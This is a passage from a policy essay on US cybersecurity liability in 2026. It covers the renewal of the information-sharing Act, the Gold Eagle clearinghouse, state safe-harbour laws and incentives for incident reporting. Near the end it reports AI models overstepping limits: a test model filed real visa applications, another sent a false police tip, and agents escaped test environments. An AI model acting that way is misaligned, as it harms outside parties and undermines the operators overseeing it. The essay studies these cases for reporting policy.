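Congress has since extended the Act through spending bills. The November 2025 extension ran to the end of January 2026. After a second, brief lapse, another bill extended the Act to September 30, and a stopgap bill then moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

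Few in Congress oppose the Act itself. Peters has sponsored two bipartisan bills to extend it to 2035, and the House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a similar bill in 2025. Officials in the Trump administration also want a simple extension.

The obstacle to a long renewal is Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act. He says he will support one only with an amendment that bars the government from pressing companies to restrict speech. Paul told Roll Call that the amendment would make it illegal to send the FBI to Twitter or Facebook to threaten them. He objects to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's contacts with social media companies under President Biden, whose administration denied that those contacts limited free speech. Peters accuses him of confusing the agency with the Act, which has the same initials.

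On November 1, 2026, 35 business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal of the Act into the annual defence bill. They argued that AI systems now find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders depend on fast information sharing, which in turn depends on legal certainty (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the bill contains the extension, but the Senate version does not. In late November the Act was still due to expire on December 11 (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*).

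The groups' argument about speed is reasonable, since a legal review that takes a day matters more when attackers need only hours. But it also counts against extending the law a few months at a time. Repeated deadlines force companies to plan for a lapse, and they probably do more than the 43-day gap did to deter the new participants Daniel was worried about.

Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal, so that Congress has time to update the definitions for AI. He thinks the existing ones arguably cover a lot of what is needed, but he wants them to include distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on a stronger model's outputs without permission. His concern has a basis in the text, because the Act's definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service. If a competitor copies a model by asking it millions of questions through ordinary consumer accounts,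 the victim might not be protected when it warns other developers.

### Gold Eagle

AI has also changed the kind of information companies can share. A few years ago a typical indicator was the address of a malicious website. Now one organisation with a good model can find thousands of flaws in other people's software, and somebody has to check them, remove the duplicates and get the flaws fixed.

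On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days, working with the security agencies and companies that volunteered. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and organise the distribution of patches, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. Helping buyers in this way is a more direct way to speed adoption than shielding vendors from liability.

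The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened on July 14. The White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" but gave no figures. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts called the promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes three groups of participants. AI companies, or others using their models, search software for flaws. The software's makers write patches. Operators of essential services, such as banks and power companies, install them. The Gold Eagle platform collects reports of flaws, validates them, removes duplicates and sends selected ones to VINCE, an older system at Carnegie Mellon University that people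 who find flaws already use to coordinate with software makers.

The White House has not named the AI developers involved in the programme, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Mayer Brown notes that the launch announcement left open how long findings would stay inside the programme, whether a software company could tell its own customers about them, and whether anyone had to promise to write or install a patch. The last two questions matter most for disclosure, because a vendor could report a flaw to the clearinghouse, receive credit for cooperating and leave its customers uninformed for months.

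### Which protection covers a submission

Officials present the 2015 Act as the legal basis for Gold Eagle, according to The Record. The Act fits the programme fairly well, because it counts a software flaw as a threat indicator and a patch as a defensive measure. But K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warns participants not to assume that the protection applies automatically. Information sent to the federal government qualifies for immunity only if it goes through an approved channel, and part of Gold Eagle's pipeline runs through a university. If a court treated the university as a private organisation, the simpler rules for private sharing would apply. If it treated the university as part of the government but decided that the company had used the wrong channel, the company could lose its immunity.

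People who find flaws in other companies' products have to rely on the Justice Department's policy on good-faith research, which does not bind state prosecutors and which a later administration could withdraw.

Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank that reports a flaw in its own systems could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The Act partly addresses this risk by barring government bodies from using submitted information to regulate a company's "lawful activities", including through enforcement, though they may use it to help write new security rules. This protection may not help a bank whose slow patching broke an existing rule, because that activity would not be lawful.

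The Act's larger gap is in its protection from lawsuits. Suppose a bank reports a flaw to the government in September, doesn't fix it, and loses customers' data through it in December. The customers cannot sue over the report or get the government's copy through a freedom of information request. But they can sue over the breach, and the bank's records will probably show that it had known about the flaw for three months. Carelessness would have been harder to prove if the bank had never looked for flaws.

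The Act therefore removes the legal risk of telling others about a flaw but not the legal risk of knowing about it. The remaining risk can push the bank to patch flaws, but it can also discourage the bank from looking for them. Congress could keep the first effect while reducing the second by protecting a company for a limited time after it reports a flaw, perhaps 30 days for a serious one. The protection would apply only if the company then installed a patch or took the system offline. The clearinghouse would already have the date of the report, so the company would only have to prove when it made the repair.

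## Laws that protect companies with a recognised security programme

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 leaves a company open to lawsuits over a breach itself. Several states have since passed laws that protect a company in such lawsuits if it was already running a security programme based on a recognised standard. These laws mainly protect the deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, rather than the vendor of its security tools.

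### Ohio's bargain

Ohio passed the first of these laws in 2018. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a qualifying business has an affirmative defence to any tort claim that poor security led to a data breach. The defence covers companies, non-profits, banks and state universities, and the text has no exception for gross negligence.

The law defines a data breach as unauthorised access to personal data and acquisition of it, with a material risk of identity theft or fraud. A ransomware gang that locks a hospital's files without copying them has not caused a data breach in this sense, so a patient whose surgery was delayed could sue as before. So could a patient hurt when a bad patch takes the system down. The defence also does not cover claims for breach of contract or claims under federal law.

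To qualify, a business must "create, maintain, and comply with" a written programme that reasonably conforms to a listed framework. It has three routes:

| Route | What counts |
|---|---|
| General frameworks | Any one or a combination of six, including the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Center for Internet Security's controls and the ISO 27000 family |
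| Regulated businesses | The whole of the federal security rules that already bind them, such as those for health records or for banks |
| Businesses that take card payments | The payment card industry's standard plus one of the six general frameworks |

When the publisher of a framework revises it, a business has one year to catch up.

The statute doesn't define "reasonably conforms", but it lists the factors that determine the appropriate scale of a programme: the size and complexity of the business, the nature of its activities, the sensitivity of the data, the cost and availability of security tools, and the business's resources. A small clinic therefore needs to do much less than a national bank.

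Nobody reviews the programme in advance, so the business has to prove after a breach that it qualified. *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, a client note from the law firm Vorys, warned that this might be hard because many of the frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process. Reviewing the programme afterwards has one advantage over the SAFETY Act, under which officials examine a product before any incident, because an Ohio court can examine what the business was doing when the intruder got in. A bank that had known about a serious flaw for three months and ignored its own patching deadline would have trouble showing that it complied with its programme.

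Companies have less reason to improve their security if they are unsure the law will protect them. Suppose a hospital has a 5% chance of a breach each year and would then owe patients $4 million, an expected cost of $200,000 a year. Bringing its programme up to a framework would cost $120,000 a year. If the hospital were sure it could prove conformity, the protection alone would justify the upgrade. If it thought it had an even chance of proving conformity, the protection would be worth only $100,000 a year, and the hospital would need some other reason to upgrade.

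The protection may be worth less than it seems, because a business that can prove it followed a good framework already has a strong defence against a negligence claim. The main difference is that without the law, a jury could still decide the framework was not enough.

### How other states changed the terms

| State | What the law shields | Who qualifies | Entry condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio (2018) | Tort claims over a data breach | Any business that handles personal data | A written programme that reasonably conforms to a listed framework |
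| Utah (2021) | Claims over poor security and, with suitable procedures in place, over the response to a breach and notice of it | Any person or business | A written programme in use at the time of the breach. No defence if the business knew of the threat and failed to act in reasonable time |
| Connecticut (2021) | Punitive damages only | Businesses that handle personal data | A listed framework, with six months to adopt revisions. No protection for gross negligence or wilful conduct |
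| Iowa (2023) | Tort claims over a data breach | Businesses that handle personal data | A listed framework, a yearly estimate of the largest probable loss, and a programme that costs at least that much to run |
| Tennessee (2024) | Class actions over a cybersecurity event | Any private entity | None, but gross negligence and wilful misconduct remain actionable |
| Texas (2025) | Punitive damages only | Businesses with fewer than 250 employees | Basic measures below 20 employees, a short list of controls from 20 to 99, a full framework from 100 |
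| Oklahoma (in force from 2026) | Civil penalties sought by the state | Entities that hold personal data | Reasonable safeguards, and notice of the breach as the law requires |

Connecticut's shield against punitive damages removes almost no liability. The state's courts award these damages only for reckless or wilful conduct and usually limit them to the cost of the lawsuit, and the shield law excludes roughly the same conduct from protection. Texas also reserves punitive damages for the worst conduct, but its shield law has no such exception. A small Texas company with a conforming programme could therefore be grossly negligent and still avoid punitive damages, though it would owe its victims ordinary compensation.

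Iowa's spending rule resembles the testing requirement in the economic model, but its threshold is far too high. A clinic that could lose $5 million in its worst probable breach, and has a 5% chance of that breach each year, has an expected annual loss of $250,000. In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed that, under fairly broad assumptions, a company should spend no more than about 37% of its expected loss on protecting information, or about $92,000 here. Iowa's rule would require the clinic to spend $5 million. Hardly any business would spend that much for a legal defence, but because each business calculates its own figure, some may underestimate it to qualify.

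Tennessee bars class actions over data breaches, and companies don't have to do anything to qualify for this protection. If a breach costs 100,000 people $100 each, almost nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $100, so the ban eliminates nearly all of a $10 million claim. Nebraska passed a similar law in 2025. These two state laws are the closest to the model's unconditional shield, and their exception for gross negligence is the only part of the court system left to discourage carelessness.

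In 2024, Florida's legislature passed a bill that went further than Ohio's law. It would have protected local governments as well as companies from liability for cybersecurity incidents if they substantially complied with a recognised standard and with the state's rules on notifying victims. Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it that June. He had generally supported limits on lawsuits, but he objected that such broad protection for substantial compliance would encourage companies to do the minimum and might leave victims without adequate recourse. He asked the bill's supporters to work with the state's cybersecurity council on an alternative.

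### What the evidence shows

Ohio's affirmative defence for companies with a recognised security programme does not appear to have defeated a data-breach claim in any published ruling, eight years after the law took effect. This is partly because an affirmative defence rarely ends a case at the start, and many data-breach cases that survive that stage settle. The defence might be lowering settlements or discouraging suits without appearing in a judgment. Companies may also avoid raising it because they would have to hand over their security records.

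There also appears to be no published study of whether breaches, security spending or lawsuits changed after any of these laws. A simple before-and-after count of breaches in Ohio would be weak evidence of the law's effect, since breaches rose and fell nationally for other reasons. Many of the businesses the Ohio law covers were already bound by federal security rules, so it may have rewarded them for what they had to do anyway.

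Researchers studying safe harbour laws have a reasonable precedent. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used the different dates at which states began to require notice of breaches to estimate the effect of those laws, and found in 2011 that they cut identity theft by about 6%. This method is harder to apply to safe harbours because a national company with one security team may face claims in every state, whether or not its home state has a safe harbour.

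Texas offers a better test because its protection stops at 250 employees. A researcher could compare businesses just below that size with those just above it, before and after September 2025. Breaches are probably too rare for this comparison to detect a change in their frequency. If 2% of businesses suffer one each year and the law cut that to 1.5%, a study would need about 11,000 businesses on each side of the threshold for a good chance of detecting the difference, and Texas is unlikely to have that many near it.

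Scans of what each business exposes to the internet would work better. If 40% of businesses had at least one serious unpatched flaw visible from outside, and the law cut that to 34%, about 1,000 businesses on each side would be enough to detect the difference. The researcher could also ask which businesses had adopted a framework. If many had but their scans were no better, that would be good evidence that they had complied only on paper. Finding no effect would be harder to interpret, because Texas offers only relief from punitive damages, which small companies rarely pay.

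### Compliance on paper

Writing a security programme is cheaper than securing a network, so deployers are tempted to choose paperwork over security, as the vendor in the economic model chose paperwork over testing. AI has strengthened this temptation, because a language model can now draft a complete set of security policies in an afternoon, while the cost of following them has fallen much less.

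A company can be certified and still have poor security. Assessors certified in September 2013 that the retailer Target met the payment card industry's standard. About two months later, thieves began stealing data on 40 million payment cards from its tills. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2014 that a detection tool from FireEye, whose products DHS later certified, had flagged the thieves' software, but that Target's security staff did not act on the alerts in time.

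Ohio's law would probably not have protected Target automatically, because the payment card standard counts only alongside a second framework. A plaintiff could also have argued that a company that ignores its alarms is not complying with its own programme. But the plaintiff would first have had to find out about the ignored alarms. The plaintiff would also have needed a lawyer willing to fund a long case against a company that held all the records, and an expert to explain why written policies and a clean audit were not enough.

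Legislators could make this easier by setting conditions that leave records: how many days the business took to install each serious patch, what share of urgent alerts it investigated, and when it last tested its backups successfully. Security systems already log most of this information. A business could still manipulate the figures, but altering logs carries more legal risk than writing an optimistic policy.

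### Standards that fall behind AI

A business that follows its framework may still be following an old version. NIST published version 1.1 of its Cybersecurity Framework in April 2018 and version 2.0 in February 2024. Ohio gives businesses a year to adopt a revised framework, so a programme designed around the 2018 text could have kept a business protected until early 2025.

Attackers' use of AI makes the delay more serious. Version 8 of the Center for Internet Security's controls calls for operating system updates at least monthly, and version 4 of the payment card standard allows a month for critical patches. Many organisations found a month demanding before AI, but it is a long time if attackers need only days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw.

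Under ordinary negligence law, a company can be liable for failing to adopt an available precaution even if most of its industry hasn't adopted it either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that they would have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new and available device. A safe harbour tied to a published standard largely prevents courts from using that reasoning to hold a hospital liable for patching monthly when neighbouring hospitals have AI tools that patch overnight.

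Ohio's law requires the scale of a programme to take account of the "cost and availability of tools" for improving security, so a plaintiff could argue that once good defensive AI is cheap, a large bank without it no longer has an appropriate programme. This wording is the part of the law most likely to speed the adoption of defensive AI, though no court appears to have tested the argument. NIST's framework goes out of date more slowly than a fixed patching deadline, because it describes results, such as finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and lets each organisation choose its methods.

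Guidance that NIST publishes separately from its framework might not count. In December 2025 it issued a preliminary draft of a profile that applies the framework to AI, including AI-enabled attacks. Ohio's one-year deadline begins when a listed framework receives a final revision, and a profile is arguably not a revision. A business could therefore keep its defence while ignoring NIST's guidance on AI.

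### What a protected deployer asks of its AI vendor

A hospital that wants Ohio's defence has to show that its purchases fit its security programme. It will probably ask an AI vendor for a security certificate, a document matching the tool's functions to a framework, and logs that it could produce in court. These records help with some risks, particularly if the logs show what an agent did. The hospital will learn little from them about how many attacks the tool misses, because the frameworks generally do not set a detection rate for the tools a business buys.

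The defence also lowers what the hospital would pay for a better tool. Suppose a breach would cost it $6 million in recovery work and lost business, plus $4 million owed to patients if it has no defence, and a more thoroughly tested tool would cut the chance of a breach from 5% to 3% a year. The improvement is worth $200,000 a year to an unprotected hospital and $120,000 to a protected one. A vendor that can charge $80,000 less for the improvement has less reason to test. The effect is limited because the hospital still bears its own losses, which are often the larger share.

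A hospital that has to pay patients may also seek reimbursement from the vendor. If the hospital owes patients nothing, it has no such payments to recover. The hospital's own losses would usually exhaust a contractual liability cap of one year's fees, so reimbursement for patient claims matters mainly where the hospital negotiated a high cap or could prove gross negligence.

Some patients would sue the vendor instead, and the vendor might try to use Ohio's defence. Any business that processes personal data can qualify, including a vendor whose tool reads hospital traffic, and the statute does not expressly require the claim to concern the defendant's own network. A vendor with well-run offices and an ISO certificate could therefore claim the defence when its product missed an attack on a customer. A court would probably ask whether the vendor's programme covered the customer's data as well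 as its own, but the statute does not rule out the vendor's argument. Ohio could do so by limiting the defence to breaches of systems that the defendant runs.

Under Utah's law, a business loses its defence if it had actual notice of a threat, didn't act on it in reasonable time and suffered a breach as a result. An AI scanner that reports 4,000 flaws gives notice of 4,000 threats to a hospital that may have staff to fix only 300 a month. However, the law does not count a risk assessment carried out to improve security as notice. Unlike the 2015 federal Act, this encourages businesses to look for flaws. But if courts treated continuous AI scanning as one long risk assessment, a hospital could be told of the same dangerous flaw every day for a year, leave it unfixed and keep its defence.

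### The telecommunications bill of 2026

The newest proposal of this kind is the Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act, which Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced on September 24, 2026. It responds to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese government-backed hacking campaign that breached at least nine American telecommunications companies. According to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*, the hackers obtained records of who called whom, when and from where, and in some cases intercepted calls and texts.

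The bill would create a working group of officials and industry members inside the Commerce Department. The group would write voluntary best practices within 18 months of the bill's passage and review them every two years or after a major incident (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). It would also set up a voluntary scheme in which independent assessors certify companies that follow the practices. Cruz argued that this would keep pace with threats better than "rigid federal mandates that quickly become outdated".

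A two-year review would improve on the six years between NIST's last two versions. An independent check before any breach would also be a stronger condition for protection than Ohio's, as long as the assessors were strict. But the companies seeking certificates would presumably choose and pay the assessors, which is a well-known reason for leniency.

The U.S. Senate bill *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (2026) covers telephone carriers and any other company in the sector or its supply chain for which the group writes best practices. Providers of cloud services and cybersecurity tools would sit on the group, so a vendor of defensive AI could help write the practices under which it is later certified. The listed categories of members do not include consumer or privacy groups.

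The bill would bar members from votes that would "directly and materially benefit" them or their employers. If a certificate brought legal protection, almost every vote on the best practices would benefit every carrier represented. A strict reading of the rule would then leave the industry members with little to vote on, while a loose one would exclude hardly anyone.

Alan Butler of EPIC criticised this bill on November 13 for limiting the liability of major technology firms and the states' authority to enforce the law against them. He thought the timing especially bad, just after a month that security experts had dubbed "Black October". The sponsors publicly promoted the bill as a way to improve resilience and cooperation. Starks and The Record both covered it the day it was introduced, and neither mentioned a limit on liability.

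Of the two limits, the one on state enforcement would probably matter more. State attorneys general can sue a carrier without facing the contract caps and the economic loss rule that obstruct private claims. Federal regulators have meanwhile pulled back. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Slams Efforts by Brendan Carr’s FCC to Roll Back Network Protection* recounts that in January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law already required carriers to secure their networks. The FCC also proposed that carriers certify their security plans annually, but it reversed course that November. If a federal law also restrained the states, few public authorities could punish a careless carrier.

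Warner had criticised the reversal, saying that existing voluntary measures alone "have not been sufficient" against state-sponsored hackers (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). Ten months later he presented his own voluntary bill as a good start. That may be a realistic judgment of what could pass, since the mandatory rules were gone and Cruz chaired the committee that would handle any replacement.

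The details of Salt Typhoon, however, weaken the case for new best practices. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that the hackers got in through weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication and flaws that had been public for years, according to CyberScoop. Every serious framework already covers these weaknesses, so the bill would have to work by giving carriers a reason to follow one. Legal protection could be that reason only if carriers expected to pay substantial sums without it.

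Republicans on the committee approved the bill in November and advanced a disputed FCC nominee in the same session, which Democrats boycotted. Johnson (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills* that the boycott left the fate of even the bipartisan bills in doubt. Democrats take control of the committee in January 2027, and if Congress has not passed the bill by then, Warner and Cruz will have to reintroduce it.

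## Protection for companies that report incidents

State safe harbour laws reward a company for the security it had before a breach, while other protections reward it for what it discloses after an incident, since disclosure can expose the company to legal action. A frank incident report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that such a record could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

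According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, product liability for software may make it even harder for companies to collect incidents. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without requiring anyone to label an event as harm. The best evidence that fear of lawsuits changes what companies write down comes from data breaches.

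### How lawyers shape a breach investigation

After a breach, a company usually hires a forensic firm to find out how the intruder got in. Plaintiffs in an American lawsuit can normally demand the firm's report, unless the company commissioned it to get legal advice or because it expected to be sued. Many companies therefore have their lawyers hire the forensic firm, and judges must decide whether the report was really commissioned for legal purposes.

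In 2019 a hacker stole data on more than 100 million people from the American bank Capital One. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give its forensic report to the people suing it. The court concluded that the bank would have wanted much the same report even without a lawsuit, because it had a contract with the forensic firm before the breach and had passed the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The ruling gave other companies' lawyers reason to hire a forensic firm under a new contract after a breach and to show its findings to as few people as possible.

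*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme, Wolff and colleagues, 2023) studied what this does to investigations, using interviews with 69 experts, data on which firms work with which insurers, and an online workshop to check its conclusions. It found that cyber insurers send most of the work to a small number of forensic firms, push down the fees and appoint lawyers to direct the technical staff. The lawyers often add contractual and communication steps that slow the response. They also advise investigators not to produce a formal report or write down how to fix the problem, and they restrict access to any documents that exist.

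Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) reached similar conclusions in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, which draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. Lawyers often kept forensic firms from talking directly to the client's staff, and preferred firms that did not already know the client's network. The lawyers also frequently refused to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing.

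The two papers share three authors and presumably many of the interviews, so they count as one body of evidence. Interviews can show that a practice is common, but not how many breaches it affects or how many later attacks a written report would have prevented. Still, people in different parts of the business described the same habits, and the lawyers' advice makes sense for a client who expects to be sued.

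The consequences for defensive AI are worst when a tool misses an attack. The vendor needs to know which signals the tool received and why it did not flag them, and much of that evidence is on the customer's machines. If the customer's lawyers allow no written report, the vendor may learn only that there was a breach. CrowdStrike did not have this problem with its outage, because the faulty file was its own.

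### When silence is cheaper

Another invented example shows how large the incentive to keep quiet can be. A vendor discovers that its tool missed an attack on a customer. If the fault becomes known, the vendor expects to pay $5 million to victims and $2 million in fines. If the vendor stays silent, there is a 20% chance that somebody traces the breach to the tool. Silence therefore has an expected cost of $1.4 million, compared with $7 million for reporting.

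If regulators waive the fine for vendors that report, reporting still costs $5 million. A vendor that stays silent loses $7 million if the incident is discovered, so reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 71% (5 divided by 7).

Regulators could instead punish concealment. If companies had a 20% chance of being caught and got no waiver for reporting, the extra penalty would have to exceed $28 million to make reporting worthwhile. Many small vendors could not pay that much.

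Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the general answer in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). The law should charge a company that reports slightly less than it could expect to pay if it kept quiet, which here means just under $1.4 million. The company then does better by reporting, and because a fault still costs it about as much as before, it has almost the same reason to avoid faults.

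This is the main theoretical argument that protection for reporting need not reduce testing, but it requires a discount rather than an exemption. If a report cancelled everything the vendor owed, the vendor's only loss from a fault would be to its reputation, as under the unconditional shield in the earlier model. A discount on private claims would also give victims a small certain payment instead of a one-in-five chance of full payment, and many of them would think that unfair.

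### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation has the best-known system for protecting people who report errors. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's.

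The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the collection of reports to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. The programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others who work in aviation. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, may phone the person who filed a report for more information. They then remove identifying details and add the report to a public database.

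The reporter gets two kinds of protection. First, FAA rules bar the agency from using a report as evidence against the person who filed it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. Second, if the FAA learns of the violation some other way, such as from radar, it can put the violation on the pilot's record but will not impose a fine or suspension. To qualify for this, the pilot must have:

- broken the rule inadvertently
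- filed the report within ten days
- had no violation found by the FAA in the previous five years
- not been involved in an accident or a crime, or shown a lack of competence

The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than 2 million, which is strong evidence that people in aviation trust it. It is harder to prove that it has made flying safer, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. NASA warns that the database cannot be used to measure how often a problem occurs, since nobody knows how many people saw it and didn't report it.

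Companies that ask for similar treatment tend not to mention how narrow the aviation scheme's protection is. It protects individuals, not airlines, and only against the FAA. The scheme doesn't cover accidents, FAA inspectors still visit, and passengers' families can still sue after a crash. Pilots also have a much stronger reason to prevent crashes than software vendors have to prevent breaches at their customers.

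An AI version would therefore protect an engineer who reported that an agent had escaped its test environment, and the report would go to a body that cannot fine the engineer's employer. It would work best for escapes that hurt nobody. An attack on another company, like the one on Hugging Face, would be the equivalent of an accident.

### Factories that report their own pollution

Under its 1995 Audit Policy, revised in 2000, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. The EPA can waive the entire portion of a fine that reflects how serious the violation was, but it normally still collects the portion that recovers what the company saved by breaking the rules.

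Suppose a factory saved $200,000 by not installing a filter, and the seriousness of the violation would add $500,000 to its penalty. If the factory qualifies for full leniency, it pays only the $200,000. If it found the problem by chance rather than through a regular audit, the EPA waives 75% of the $500,000, and the factory pays $325,000. In both cases, the factory loses the money it saved by breaking the rule.

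The conditions would translate fairly easily to AI incidents:

| EPA condition | Possible equivalent for an AI incident |
|---|---|
| The company found the violation before a regulator or plaintiff did | No relief if a victim, official or outside researcher found the incident first |
| It disclosed the violation in writing within 21 days | A much shorter deadline, because other customers may be running the same model |
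| It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and repaired the damage | The vendor restricts the agent at once and pays to restore the systems it damaged |
| It took steps to prevent a repeat | The vendor adds a test that would have caught the fault |
| It had not committed the same or a closely related violation there in three years | No relief for a second escape of the same kind |
| The violation caused no serious harm or imminent danger | No relief if people were hurt |
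| It cooperated with the agency | The vendor hands over complete logs |

Advocates of independent audits for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, have proposed similar terms. A developer would get relief for problems it disclosed promptly and corrected, but none if it acted in bad faith. Bad faith would have to include misleading the auditor. It would also have to include knowing about a problem for months and reporting it only when a journalist called, because otherwise a company could withhold a finished report until it expected exposure.

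More than 20 states passed their own environmental audit laws in the 1990s. Some grant immunity from penalties, while others let companies keep their audit documents out of court. The EPA opposed the second approach because it hides evidence, as the lawyers' methods in breach investigations also do.

### Did the companies that came forward behave better?

Researchers have studied the Audit Policy more closely than any safe harbour in cybersecurity. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, or if they were in states that granted immunity for what they reported.

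In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted their attention away from facilities that had reported themselves, and that those facilities later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. They concluded that the lighter enforcement was justified.

*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) used data on hazardous waste and also found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to report, and that those that reported could expect fewer inspections afterwards. But facilities with poor records gained more from this than facilities with good ones, so a company could report a minor violation to avoid inspections that might uncover a serious one. This is plausible because many reports under the policy concerned missing paperwork. *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-Term Compliance?* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011)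 studied manufacturers in Michigan and found no significant long-run effect of audits on compliance with hazardous waste rules.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Companies with a history of poor compliance were much less likely to do so. A study that averages over companies with good and poor compliance records, or over strict and lax regulators, could easily find no effect.

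All of these studies are limited because companies chose whether to report. A new, conscientious manager might lead a factory both to report its violations and to improve, and the researchers can only partly adjust for that. But the finding about inspections is consistent across two teams and two kinds of pollution. It also fits the calculation above, in which a waiver achieves little when discovery is unlikely.

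### Washington's turn from threats to relief

Until the autumn of 2026, AI companies mostly decided for themselves how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script*. Axios reported that the Trump administration's framework for advanced models included no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents before a model's release. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but it is far from clear that the Hugging Face attack counted as one, according to commentary from LawAI, a legal research group. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold. OpenAI notified the European authorities, although EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

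On October 9, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, demanded immediate disclosure and repair. Anthropic had just disclosed several incidents. One of its test models was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real State Department site and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

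The task force's leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They attached no penalty to the warning, and the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on October 15. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the meeting started a 120-day period for the group's work, which would end in mid-February 2027. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, took charge of designing the reporting system.

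The next day NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's safeguards, whether or not any outsider is affected. It treats near-misses separately and sets up channels for reporting both. Hoefer explains that the agencies want developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse root causes and write after-action reports. Breach lawyers advise their clients not to create such documents.

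At a meeting on November 12, the task force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, could report flaws and attacks "without fear of legal consequences", according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) stressed that the discussion created no new legal protection.

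Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software company, goes further and describes the 12 months or more of flexibility that the task force urged on agencies as limiting AI companies' regulatory liability. Agencies had reportedly heard that their standards for taking action might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information.

Bloomberg reported in December that the administration planned to send agencies a presidential memorandum on a safe harbour for reporting cyber threats. According to *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the story, the memorandum would tell agencies to review their policies so that they could limit the liability of people and companies that find a flaw or incident and voluntarily report it to repair or prevent damage. It would cover incidents that no law requires a company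 to disclose. An official said that a company that reports an incident would still be responsible for dealing with it and preventing another.

In this December account, agencies have 12 months to act, whereas in November 12 months was the minimum length of the relief. If the later version is right, a company might not know until the end of 2027 what consequences it would face for reporting an incident.

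### What the federal relief would be worth

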